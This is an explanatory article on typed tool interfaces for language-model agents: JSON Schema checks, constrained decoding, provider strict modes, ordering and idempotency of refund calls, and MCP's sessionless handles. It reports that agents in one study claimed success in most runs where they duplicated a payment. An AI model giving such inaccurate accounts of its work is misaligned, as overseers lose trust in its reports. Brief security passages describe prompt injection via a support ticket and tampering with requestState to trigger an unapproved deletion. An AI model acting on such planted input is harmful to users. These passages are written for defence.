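# Typed tool interfaces for language-model agents, and what they leave unconstrained in the order and effects of actions

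## How a language model acts through tools

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. It requests an action, receives the result and continues until it finishes the task or something stops it. The model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions by running tools, which are operations such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending an email. A typed tool interface fixes the form of the model's requests. The developer gives each tool a name, a prose description and a schema (a machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool accepts), and software can check each request against the schema before the tool runs.

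That check covers one request at a time, but most useful jobs take several, often in a particular order and with some steps that must happen only once. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and the shape of their inputs and outputs, and the model determines when and how to call them. Unless someone adds another control, the model therefore also determines the order of the calls and whether any are repeated.

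### One call, step by step

Suppose an assistant that handles refunds for an online shop has four tools. `find_order` fetches the details of an order, `check_policy` returns whether the shop's rules allow a refund and for how much, `issue_refund` pays the money back, and `email_customer` sends the customer a message. This is an ordinary job for an agent. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among its examples of what a tool might do.

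The developer could describe `issue_refund` like this, using JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which JSON values are acceptable:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay money back to the customer for one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000 },
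      "reason": { "type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "lost"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A call then goes through five steps.

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message together with the descriptions of all four tools. OpenAI's system inserts the descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the conversation, so the model reads them as text like everything else.
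2. The model replies with a structured call in place of prose. Each call carries an identifier, so that the harness can later match the result to it.
3. The harness checks the call against the schema. *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for agents' tool calls, applies a typical set of tests: the call has every required field and no undeclared ones, each value has the right type, and numbers and strings stay within the stated limits. A call that fails gets an error message.
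4. If the call passes, the harness runs the code behind the tool. The model never sees this code.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model, which either requests another call or writes its final answer.

This call satisfies the schema above:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A1042", "amount_cents": 4000, "reason": "damaged" }
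}
```

A call is schema-valid if it names an existing tool and gives it acceptable arguments, as this one does. This call would still be schema-valid if order A1042 belonged to someone else or the goods had cost 15 dollars.

For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's program receives only the result. A model can also request several calls in one response, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. The refund assistant could therefore request `issue_refund` and `email_customer` together, writing the email before it receives the refund's result. OpenAI offers a setting that limits each response to at most one call, which prevents the model from requesting both together, but the model could still send the email first.

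### Effects and order

Two of the assistant's tools only read. The other two have side effects, meaning changes outside the conversation: `issue_refund` moves money and `email_customer` puts a message in somebody's inbox. The shop wants three things of any run in which it pays a refund:

- both look-ups come before the refund;
- the refund comes before the email;
- there is only one refund.

These are order rules, which are requirements on the trace, the sequence of calls and results in one run of the agent. The schema for `issue_refund` cannot express them, because it describes a single JSON object and each rule concerns several calls. Suppose the assistant first emails "your refund is on its way", then pays 40 dollars without looking anything up. Both calls are valid under their schemas, but the assistant has broken two of the rules.

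It may also have been lucky. If the order was real and the policy did allow 40 dollars, the shop's accounts would be correct. Anthropic's article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trace from the outcome for this kind of reason. The outcome is the final state of the environment. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The article's sample test for a refund conversation covers both the outcome and the trace: it checks that the refund went through and the ticket is resolved, and that the agent called the tools for verifying the customer's identity, paying a refund of no more than 100 and sending a confirmation.

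The rule about a single refund would matter less if `issue_refund` were idempotent. An operation is idempotent when doing it twice has the same effect on state as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, unlike adding 40 dollars to a bank balance. A draft internet standard by Jena applies this idea to web requests. Under HTTP's rules, repeating a GET, PUT or DELETE request should have the same intended effect as sending it once. POST, which services commonly use to create things such as payments, has no such guarantee.

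### A run with five valid calls and two refunds

Assume now that `issue_refund` pays out every time it runs. Not every refund tool does. For *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a simulated billing service for testing agents and made its refund operation naturally idempotent, while new charges, posts and emails in the same test could all duplicate. With a tool that pays out every time, a run might begin with a customer writing that the lamp in order A1042, which cost 40 dollars, arrived broken.

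| Step | Call | Schema check | Result the model sees | Change outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_order` for A1042 | valid | delivered, 40 dollars, paid by card | none |
| 2 | `check_policy` for A1042, damaged | valid | refund allowed, up to 40 dollars | none |
| 3 | `issue_refund` for A1042, 4000 cents, damaged | valid | timeout, no reply | service pays 40 dollars |
| 4 | `issue_refund` for A1042, 4000 cents, damaged | valid | success | service pays another 40 dollars |
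| 5 | `email_customer`: "We have refunded 40 dollars" | valid | sent | customer receives a wrong figure |

In step 3, the payment service issued the refund, but the network lost the reply. The call timed out, so the assistant tried again in step 4, and the customer received 80 dollars in total. The run follows the rules about look-ups and the email but breaks the rule allowing only one refund. The calls in steps 3 and 4 are identical, so no test that checks each call in isolation could accept the first and reject the second.

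The retry in step 4 was a reasonable guess, because a timeout doesn't tell the caller whether the effect happened. As Xu (2026) explains in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, retrying risks doing the thing twice, and assuming success may hide the fact that it never happened. If the service had failed before paying, the retry would have been right, and an assistant that skipped it would have emailed the customer about money that was never going to arrive. Wang (2026) makes the same point more formally in *Callability Is Not Operability*. If two states of the world produce the same observation but call for different next steps, more reasoning by the model can't guarantee the right one.

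The assistant has no read-back, a query made after a write to check whether it took effect. If `find_order` also returned past refunds, the assistant could call it again after the timeout and would probably see the first payment. The payment might not appear yet if the service is slow to show new records or if the timed-out request is still on its way.

The cheerful email in step 5 is also realistic. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an effect. A shop that relied on its assistant's summaries would usually not learn about the second payment.

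### How these interfaces developed

Researchers had language models using tools before commercial APIs supported it. In 2022 the ReAct method had models alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searches, and in early 2023 Meta's Toolformer trained a model to insert calls to tools like a calculator into its own text. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI added function calling, which lets a model return structured tool calls in place of prose, to its commercial API and announced it in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Developers described functions in JSON Schema, and OpenAI had fine-tuned two of its models to recognise when a function was needed and reply with matching JSON. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the same day, the programmer Simon Willison called the feature effectively an implementation of ReAct. The announcement recommended that applications ask the user to confirm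 before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but the API did not enforce this.

At that stage the models often got the format wrong. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40%. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a new model reached 100% on that test through training and constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema while the model is writing. The company noted that the values could still be wrong even when the output matched the schema.

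Each application still needed its own connector for each system it used. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that lets a client program discover and call tools offered by a server. The project's own introduction, Model Context Protocol (2026), compares it to a USB-C port. In December 2025, MCP moved to the new Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers at the time. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits over 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

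This growth changes the refund problem somewhat. When one team writes the tools, the prompt and the harness, someone on the team presumably knows that the policy check comes first. With MCP, an outside developer may have written `issue_refund`. That developer may know what order of calls is safe and whether a call can be safely repeated, but the agent benefits only if the developer puts this information where the agent or its harness can use it.

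### Where the rules could go

Several parts of an agent system could govern the order and effects of actions. Li compares the model, the harness and the tool's contract, looking at duplicates in particular. Wang argues for a fourth, the interface that the agent sees, which includes the schema and the information around it.

For most developers, the easiest option is to change the schema, and with it the choice of tools. OpenAI recommends designing arguments so that they can't express invalid states, and merging functions that always run in sequence. The shop could follow this advice and replace its four tools with a single `refund_order`, whose ordinary code does the look-ups, pays and sends the email in a fixed order. This works well if every refund follows the same path, but badly if the assistant has to read the policy result and offer the customer a choice between money and a replacement.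 A schema is also limited in what it can express about a single request. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that take food orders, points out that a schema can require the quantity to be a whole number but can't ensure that the agent turned down a dish containing the customer's allergen. It recommends never letting schema-valid output execute a transaction directly. Wang wants the interface to carry more information, such as whether an interrupted call took effect or is safe to repeat.

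Developers can also give the model the rules through training or instructions. OpenAI's guide tells them to use the system prompt to describe when to use each function and when not to. Unlike the alternatives, a capable model can handle cases that no written rule covers. But it may not follow its instructions, and even when it does, it can act only on what it can observe. Li found that the strongest models almost never duplicated a write when an immediate read-back could show what had happened, but often did when the original request was still pending.

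The harness has access to the whole trace. It can include a guard, software that allows, blocks or changes a proposed call according to rules. The guard can block `issue_refund` until both look-ups have returned, and block it again after one payment. OpenAI's API already lets a developer restrict the model to a subset of its tools from one request to the next, so the harness could make `issue_refund` unavailable until it's needed. But someone has to write these rules, and after a timeout neither the harness nor the model can tell whether the refund went through. If it failed and the guard blocks a second attempt, the customer gets no refund.

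A tool's contract is what the service behind it guarantees about the tool's effects. Services usually prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the service carries out requests with the same label only once. If steps 3 and 4 had used the same key, the second request would have returned the original refund and paid nothing more. But the guarantee covers only the service that provides it. A payment service has no record of whether the assistant read the shop's policy or emailed the customer too early. It could require an approval number issued by `check_policy` and verify it before paying. This would enforce one of the order rules from outside the agent, but the shop would have to persuade the payment company to build the check or put its own service between the agent and the payment service.

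## What is checked in a single call

The schema for `issue_refund` covers most of what developers usually ask of JSON Schema: types, required fields, a list of allowed values (an enumeration) and a numerical range. JSON Schema can also express patterns and conditions. A pattern could require every order number to be a letter followed by four digits. If the shop wanted a photo of each damaged item, it could add an optional `photo_id` field and a rule that makes it compulsory when the reason is "damaged":

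```json
{
  "if": {
    "properties": { "reason": { "const": "damaged" } },
    "required": ["reason"]
  },
  "then": { "required": ["photo_id"] }
}
```

All of these rules apply only to the JSON object itself. Standard JSON Schema can't require one number in an object to be smaller than another, and it can't look up order A1042 to find out what the lamp cost.

### Where the check happens

Software can check a call while the model is writing it, when the harness receives it, or inside the tool. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid call. A validator in the harness checks the finished call, so it can apply all of JSON Schema, including rules that constrained decoding may not support. The tool's own code has access to the shop's records, so it can also confirm that the order exists and belongs to this customer, and that the refund doesn't exceed the price.

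When a harness validator rejects a call, the model receives an error message and can reconsider. Constrained decoding gives the model no such signal. Suppose a customer wants a refund because the lamp is the wrong colour, but the shop's tool accepts only "damaged", "late" or "lost" as a reason. With only a validator, the model might write "wrong colour", get an error and ask the customer or a colleague what to do. With constrained decoding, once the model has started the call it has to write one of the three accepted reasons, so the shop receives a valid call with a false reason. Adding "other" to the list fixes this case, but the developer has to think of it first.

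Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that strict mode removes the need to validate and retry tool calls. Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to validate the values, because an output can comply with the schema and still be wrong. The two are compatible if Anthropic's advice covers only the form of the call.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks a token. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks.

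1. Before the model starts writing, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates the acceptable texts.
2. As the model writes, a parser keeps track of the current position in the grammar, for example "inside the value of `reason`".
3. The software works out which tokens could come next in some valid text. It masks all the others, which means setting their probability to zero.
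4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token and updates the parser. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the object is complete.

If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is *p(t)* divided by the sum of *p(u)* over every *u* in *A*.

Take the `reason` field, with its three values "damaged", "late" and "lost". The customer has written that the lamp arrived broken, and the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the value. With some invented probabilities, the next step looks like this:

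| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `broken` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `damaged` | 0.30 | yes | 0.88 |
| `other` | 0.06 | no | 0 |
| `l` | 0.04 | yes, it could begin "late" or "lost" | 0.12 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.34, so the probability of `damaged` rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.34, or 0.88. If the software picks `damaged`, the parser allows only the closing quotation mark next. If it picks `l`, the parser allows only `ate` and `ost`.

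That second path can produce the wrong value. Suppose the model gave `l` its 4% because it was about to write "lamp broken", and would have continued to "late" or "lost" only once in a hundred times. The mask allows `l` because a valid value starts with it, then blocks `amp`. The assistant now records the refund as late or lost about 12% of the time, although the model's own probabilities made "damaged" 750 times likelier than those two values together. This happens because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely it is. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) cites work on this effect by Reddy and colleagues, who call the output "locally valid yet semantically incorrect".

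An enumeration needs only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding, compiles schemas into such machines. This is enough for `issue_refund`, because its nesting has a fixed depth. A schema for a comment thread has no fixed depth, because each comment can hold replies and each reply is itself a comment. The text must close exactly as many brackets as it opened, but an automaton with 100 states can't distinguish 101 different depths, so at some depth it will accept the wrong number of closing brackets. The parser also needs a stack, adding an entry for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and it can handle context-free grammars, which allow nesting to any depth. OpenAI also lets developers write a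 context-free grammar for a tool's input in place of a JSON Schema.

### What strict modes guarantee and exclude

Anthropic's strict mode guarantees that the tool named in a call exists and that the arguments match its schema. OpenAI's strict mode provides a similar guarantee for arguments. According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the ANY and VALIDATED modes ensure that calls follow the schema, but AUTO, the default when an application uses only its own functions, does not guarantee this.

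OpenAI's defaults could mislead a developer. If a request to its newer Responses API omits `strict`, OpenAI tries to convert the schema into a form that strict mode accepts. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false` in the response. The older Chat Completions API uses best effort unless the developer asks for strict mode.

All three providers support only part of JSON Schema, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google's guide. Google widened its support in November 2025 (*Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, 2025). The Google column below describes schemas for formatted answers. For function calls, Google supports a subset of the schema language from OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services.

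| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | yes, except on fine-tuned models | no | yes |
| Text patterns | yes, except on fine-tuned models | simple ones | not listed |
| Optional fields | only by allowing a null value | up to 24 per request | yes |
| Recursive schemas | yes | no | not listed |
| Size | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting | 20 strict tools per request, 180 seconds to compile | may reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

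The refund schema would therefore work in OpenAI's strict mode, but Anthropic's API would reject it because of the limits on `amount_cents`. The shop would have to remove the limits and check the amount in the harness or the tool. The photo rule has a similar problem, since none of the three providers lists `if` and `then` among its supported features. A developer can often get the same effect with `anyOf`, which lists alternative sub-schemas. Here, one would cover damaged goods with a photo, and another would cover late or lost goods without one. OpenAI doesn't allow `anyOf` at the top level, so the alternatives would have to go inside a field.

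Some of these exclusions exist because of the computation needed to compile the grammar. Anthropic estimates that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and it advises developers with many tools to use strict mode only for those where a violation would do real damage.

The guarantees also have exceptions. The output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing. When a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one response, OpenAI turns off strict mode for those calls. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enumerated values. A model choosing from a list that contains "Conversation topic 3" may return "Conversation Topic 3" without an error, so Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values.

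### Choosing which tool may come next

OpenAI and Google also provide settings that control tool choice. By default the model can call any number of tools or none. OpenAI lets the harness require at least one call, force a call to one named function or forbid calls. The harness can also limit the model to a list of allowed tools while leaving the full set of descriptions in the prompt unchanged, which saves money because OpenAI can reuse work from earlier requests. Google's ANY mode forces the model to call a function, its NONE mode prohibits function calls, and a list of allowed function names narrows the choice.

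The harness can change these settings with each new request. The refund assistant's harness could do the following:

1. Allow only `find_order` at the start.
2. When the order details come back, allow only `check_policy`.
3. If the policy permits a refund, allow only `issue_refund`.
4. When the payment succeeds, allow only `email_customer`.

The harness would also need OpenAI's limit of one call per response. An allowed list restricts which tools the model calls but not how many times, so without this limit the model could request two refunds together at stage 3. With both settings, the harness enforces all three of the shop's order rules as long as every call returns a clear result. The developer's code has to record what has happened and decide what to allow next, while the API only applies the list it receives with each request.

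Forcing a call is riskier than allowing one. If the customer forgot to give an order number and the harness forces `find_order`, the model still has to put something in `order_id`. Google's VALIDATED mode avoids this by letting the model either call an allowed function or reply in ordinary language, so it could ask for the number.

The lists also don't restrict arguments. The assistant could look up A1042, check the policy for A1042 and then refund A1043. OpenAI recommends not asking the model for values the program already has. In its example, the function `submit_refund()` takes no arguments and the developer's code supplies the order number, so the model cannot write the wrong one at that point.

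### How well constrained decoding works in practice

A constrained-decoding system could achieve perfect compliance by rejecting every difficult schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), which tested six systems on about 10,000 real-world schemas, therefore reports three figures. Declared coverage is the share of schemas a system accepts. Empirical coverage is the share for which its outputs are valid in testing. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. A system that accepts 60 schemas out of 100 and produces valid output for 45 has a declared coverage of 60%, an empirical coverage of 45% and a compliance rate of 75%. Similarly, the 100% score OpenAI reported in 2024 doesn't show how many other schemas its strict mode would accept.

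*ExtractBench* (2026) found this problem in commercial products. It tested how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google extract data from documents with the schema in the prompt, then repeated all 210 extractions with the providers' structured output modes. Each provider rejected some features of JSON Schema, and even when a provider accepted the schema, accuracy sometimes fell. For US companies' financial filings, which needed a 369-field schema, no output was valid in either setup. *ExtractBench*'s explanation is that constrained decoding enforces the full structure at every token, so a model in difficulty can't fall back on a simpler, partial answer. Tool calls usually have much smaller schemas. `issue_refund` has three fields, and nothing in these results suggests that a current strict mode would have trouble with it.

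Valid output can still contain wrong values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* measured structural failures and errors of meaning separately on models of increasing size. Constrained decoding removed the structural failures, but errors of meaning remained, and their number depended on the size of the model. Two other benchmarks also score values separately from format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) checks each field of an answer, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) gives small models synthetic tasks whose answers a program can verify.

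### Does the format harm reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether making a model follow a format makes it less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared a JSON mode, prompts that asked for a particular format, and a two-step method in which the model answered in ordinary prose, then converted the answer. Strict formats could reduce performance on reasoning tasks but improve accuracy on classification tasks, where the model picks a label. For most models, the two-step method scored almost the same as unrestricted prose, although the small LLaMA 3 8B lost a little through conversion errors.

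The order of the fields was one of the causes. A model writes from left to right, so if the `answer` field comes before the `explanation` field, the explanation can't influence the answer. Developers can still get this order wrong by accident because providers order fields differently. OpenAI's models write fields in the order the schema lists them, but Anthropic's write required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation listed first would still come after a required answer.

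*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking shouldn't make the model worse if the prompt asks for the same format that the grammar enforces, because masking then removes only invalid outputs. In its experiments, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and format. It also found that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than reasoning in free text, which agrees with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. The argument seems a little too strong, since masking can also shift probability between valid answers, as it did from "damaged" to "late" and "lost" in the example above. But the experiments separate the effect of writing in JSON from the effect of having software enforce it, two effects that people often confuse.

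*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports results that both sides could cite. It tested many models on producing four kinds of record, first as plain JSON and then with constrained decoding, and scored the first attempt and the final result.

| Record | Plain JSON, first attempt | Constrained, first attempt | Plain JSON, final | Constrained, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 94.8% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
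| Order | 81.9% | 78.6% | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Company | 18.6% | 21.9% | 43.8% | 48.1% |
| Invoice | 90.0% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 95.2% |

On average, constrained decoding lowered first-attempt scores by two or three points for three of the four records, but improved the final results for all four. The effect varied widely between models. Weaker models tended to gain, while Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. Since the averages barely moved, that drop looks more like a poor fit between the model and the software running it than a general drawback of using JSON. *The Constraint Tax* similarly attributes the measured behaviour to the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator. A developer who changes any of these should probably test again.

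For tool calls, the harm to reasoning is largely avoidable because the arguments are short and the model can think before it writes them. Anthropic applies its grammars only to what the model writes after its thinking. For unusual formats that need a custom grammar, OpenAI warns that the model may drift into long or repetitive output that fits the grammar but is wrong. It suggests a tighter grammar, a better prompt or more reasoning effort.

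### Calls that pass every check

If the refund tool paid any refund requested, three mistakes would still get through even if the assistant had a perfect strict mode and a validator in the harness that applied all of JSON Schema.

The assistant could use a real order number that belongs to someone else. A1024 and A1042 both fit the pattern, and if both orders exist, even `find_order` will return a normal-looking result for the wrong one.

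The amount could be within range but not owed. The limit of 20,000 cents allows for the most expensive goods in the shop, so a refund of 14,000 cents for a 40-dollar lamp passes. The harness could rewrite the schema with a maximum of 4,000 once `check_policy` has returned, at least with a provider that supports ranges, though OpenAI notes that the first request with any new schema is slower. Google, like OpenAI in 2023, recommends confirming consequential calls with the user. Confirmation could catch a wrong order number, but a customer has little reason to object to an extra 100 dollars.

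Finally, the assistant could make a correct call too early, requesting 4,000 cents for the damaged lamp before `check_policy` has returned. A validator that receives only the call can't distinguish it from the same call made after `check_policy` returns, just as it can't distinguish the two identical refund requests made before and after the timeout.

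## What the Model Context Protocol specifies and leaves open

When an outside developer writes `issue_refund`, the shop's harness gets most of its information about the tool through MCP. The protocol would therefore be a natural place for rules about the order and repetition of calls, but its current version, 2026-07-28, has very few. It specifies how a client finds a tool, calls it and reads the result. The server's own code has to check whether a call comes too early or repeats an earlier one.

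No newer version exists yet. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), two of the project's lead maintainers, set a target release date of 30 March 2027 for the next one. The specification marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and permissions with MAY.

### Finding and calling a tool

An MCP client is the part of the harness that talks to servers. It sends a `tools/list` request to learn which tools a server offers and a `tools/call` request to run one. Each entry in the list has the usual name, description and input schema. According to the official MCP page on tools, an entry can also include an output schema, which describes the structured part of the tool's results, and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour.

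Since July, input schemas can use conditionals and alternatives, among other features, as long as the top level of the schema is an object (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A refund server can therefore publish the photo rule for damaged goods as written, with `if` and `then`. A provider's strict mode may not enforce the rule, but the server must, because MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

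An output schema for `check_policy` could require a true-or-false field called `allowed` and a whole number called `max_cents`. The server must return results that match the schema, and the client should check that they do. But a schema can't compare one tool's result with another tool's arguments, so it can't ensure that a refund's `amount_cents` stays within the `max_cents` that `check_policy` returned.

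MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means there is a problem with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true, and covers invalid values, broken business rules and failures of the service behind the tool. The client should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and try again. The client may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to be able to fix them.

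That works well for a date in the wrong format, but less well for a payment service that failed halfway, because `isError` doesn't indicate whether the money was already sent. The timeout in the refund run produces neither kind of error, since no reply arrives.

The July release also removed a client's ability to reconnect to a broken response stream and pick up what it had missed. The client now has to send the call again with a new request ID, and Nango, an integration vendor, warns that tools may need their own protection against duplicates. The request ID can't prevent duplicates because it only matches a reply to a request, and the tools page defines no field for an idempotency key. A developer can add one as an ordinary argument, but then the model or the harness has to use the same key when it repeats the call.

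### From sessions to handles

Until July, a client could open a session with a server, which then identified the client by a session ID on each request. The server could store data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The new version has no sessions. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's details, so if a company runs many copies of its server, any of them can answer any request.

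MCP removed sessions partly to make scaling easier. The proposal that removed them, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), also cites the unpredictable length of a session. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A shopping cart tied to the session would have been lost between tool calls in ChatGPT and shared by every conversation in a desktop application. Few servers seem to have relied on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, 90% had no application-level reference to the session ID, and 2.5% stored application state under it.

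A server that needs to remember something now returns a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. Alexander's example is a tool called `create_basket`, which returns a `basket_id` for later calls to `add_item` and `checkout`. In the refund case, `check_policy` could return an approval:

```json
{
  "structuredContent": {
    "allowed": true,
    "max_cents": 4000,
    "approval_id": "apr_7d1f09"
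  }
}
```

The developer would then make `approval_id` a required argument of `issue_refund`:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "approval_id": "apr_7d1f09",
    "order_id": "A1042",
    "amount_cents": 4000,
    "reason": "damaged"
  }
}
```

The schema can only require that some string is present, and a model could make one up. The server enforces the rule that approval comes before payment by looking up the approval and checking it against the customer's order and the amount. If the server also marks the approval as used when it pays, repeating the call after a timeout doesn't pay the customer again. The server should return the original result for the repeated call, because a refusal alone wouldn't show whether the customer had received the money.

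MCP plays no part in these checks because the protocol treats a handle as an ordinary string. As Alexander acknowledges, nothing declares that the output of `create_basket` feeds `add_item`, so the model has to infer this from names and descriptions. For the same reason, a harness can't reliably tell from the tool list that `create_basket` must be called before `add_item`. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could add a way to declare the connection, through shared schema definitions or an annotation.

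### Why the maintainers want handles to be visible

The maintainers consider handles better than hidden session state in many cases, because the model can reason about them and combine them across tools. Alexander gives the example of a main agent that starts several subagents to research products. The subagents should all add to one cart, but each needs its own browser. Sharing a session would make them interfere with each other's browsing, while separate sessions would leave them with separate carts. With handles, the main agent creates one cart and gives its ID to every subagent, and each subagent opens its own browser. The handles also stay in the transcript, so they are still there when the user reopens the conversation on another device.

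Visible state also prevents one kind of ordering mistake. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes tools that depend on a hidden `currentEnvironment` setting. If two calls select different environments, or the client retries one of them after a timeout, later results depend on which selection came last. Naming the environment in every call removes this dependence.

In return, the model has to include the right handle in each later call that needs it. It could copy a handle wrongly, or lose it when the harness summarises a long conversation to save space. Alexander replies that current models already copy file paths and commit hashes reliably, though the proposal gives no measurements. A summary that drops the basket's ID would probably also drop what the model knew about the basket's contents.

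### Revealing a payment tool only after a check

MCP now forbids servers from revealing their tools in stages, as some used to do. Previously, a database server could start with only `connect_database` and add `query` once the connection succeeded. A refund server could have kept `issue_refund` off the list until `check_policy` approved the refund. A server's tool list may still change over time and depend on the caller's credentials, but it must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests on the connection.

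The new rule is meant to allow caching. When any server might change its list during a session, a client has to fetch every list again for each new subagent. Under the new rule, the main agent can fetch each list once and share it with subagents.

The refund server therefore has to list `issue_refund` from the start, reject calls that lack a valid approval, and return an error with the instruction to run `check_policy` first. Alexander recommends the same approach for the database server. The model may waste a call on `issue_refund` before it has approval. But this protects better than leaving the tool off the list until then, because that doesn't by itself stop a client from calling the tool by name.

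The rule applies to servers, so the shop's harness can still hide the tool from the model with the allowed-tool settings that OpenAI and Google provide. Because the tool list may depend on credentials, the shop could also wait until after the policy check to issue a credential that permits refunds, though this is probably too elaborate for a 40-dollar lamp.

### Security objections to handles

A handle appears in the conversation, where an attacker may be able to read it or plant one. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, mainly worries about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Instructions in a support ticket could get the attacker a valid handle without any direct contact with the server. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports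 that the security company Akamai warned before the release that attackers could hijack workflows by manipulating state the client holds.

The maintainers respond that knowing a handle shouldn't be enough to use it, just as knowing the address of a private Google document isn't enough to open it. The server should check on every call that the caller may use the handle. A server without logins can't do this, so its handles need to be random, hard to guess and short-lived. Alexander adds that session IDs had the same weakness. MCP's Python SDK, for example, accepted a session ID without checking that the caller had opened the session.

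Kale also recommends checking handles on every request, but objects that this work now falls on individual developers. MCP's advice on handles is non-binding, although it does require servers to have access controls.

A check on the caller can also fail to distinguish between customers. If the refund assistant serves all customers through one shop account, every approval belongs to the same caller. A customer could paste someone else's approval number into the chat, and a server that checked only the account would accept it. This is another reason for the server to compare the approval with the order and the customer.

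### Calls that stop to ask a question

Sometimes a tool needs an answer from the user before it can finish. In earlier versions of MCP, the server held a connection open and sent its question through it. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explain why this was hard to run at scale: one copy of the server might ask the question while the user's answer went to another copy. Their replacement, now part of the specification, works without anyone holding a connection open:

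1. The client calls `issue_refund`.
2. The server ends the call with the result type `input_required`. It attaches its question and, if needed, a string called `requestState` that records how far it had got.
3. The client gets the answer from the user.
4. The client sends the original call again with a new request ID, the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
5. Any copy of the server can now finish the job.

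In step 2, the client might receive this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund 40 dollars for order A1042?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
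        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "v1.kT9xQ2..."
}
```

A server can use this to impose an order within one tool. Roth and colleagues give the example of a bug tracker whose rules require a reason for closing a bug and, if the reason is "duplicate", a link to the original. For a duplicate, the server requests the reason, then the link, and updates the record only when it has both.

`requestState` is the weak point because it passes through the client. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a hypothetical server that stores "step 1, delete files a, b and c" in a form that the client can edit. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and substitutes a different file. The server then treats the deletion as already approved by the user and deletes that file.

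Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects permissions, access to resources or business decisions, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any altered copy. The server should also tie the string to the user and the original request, and give it a short expiry time. Developers using the official Python SDK can leave the sealing and checking to a component described in Model Context Protocol's *request_state*.

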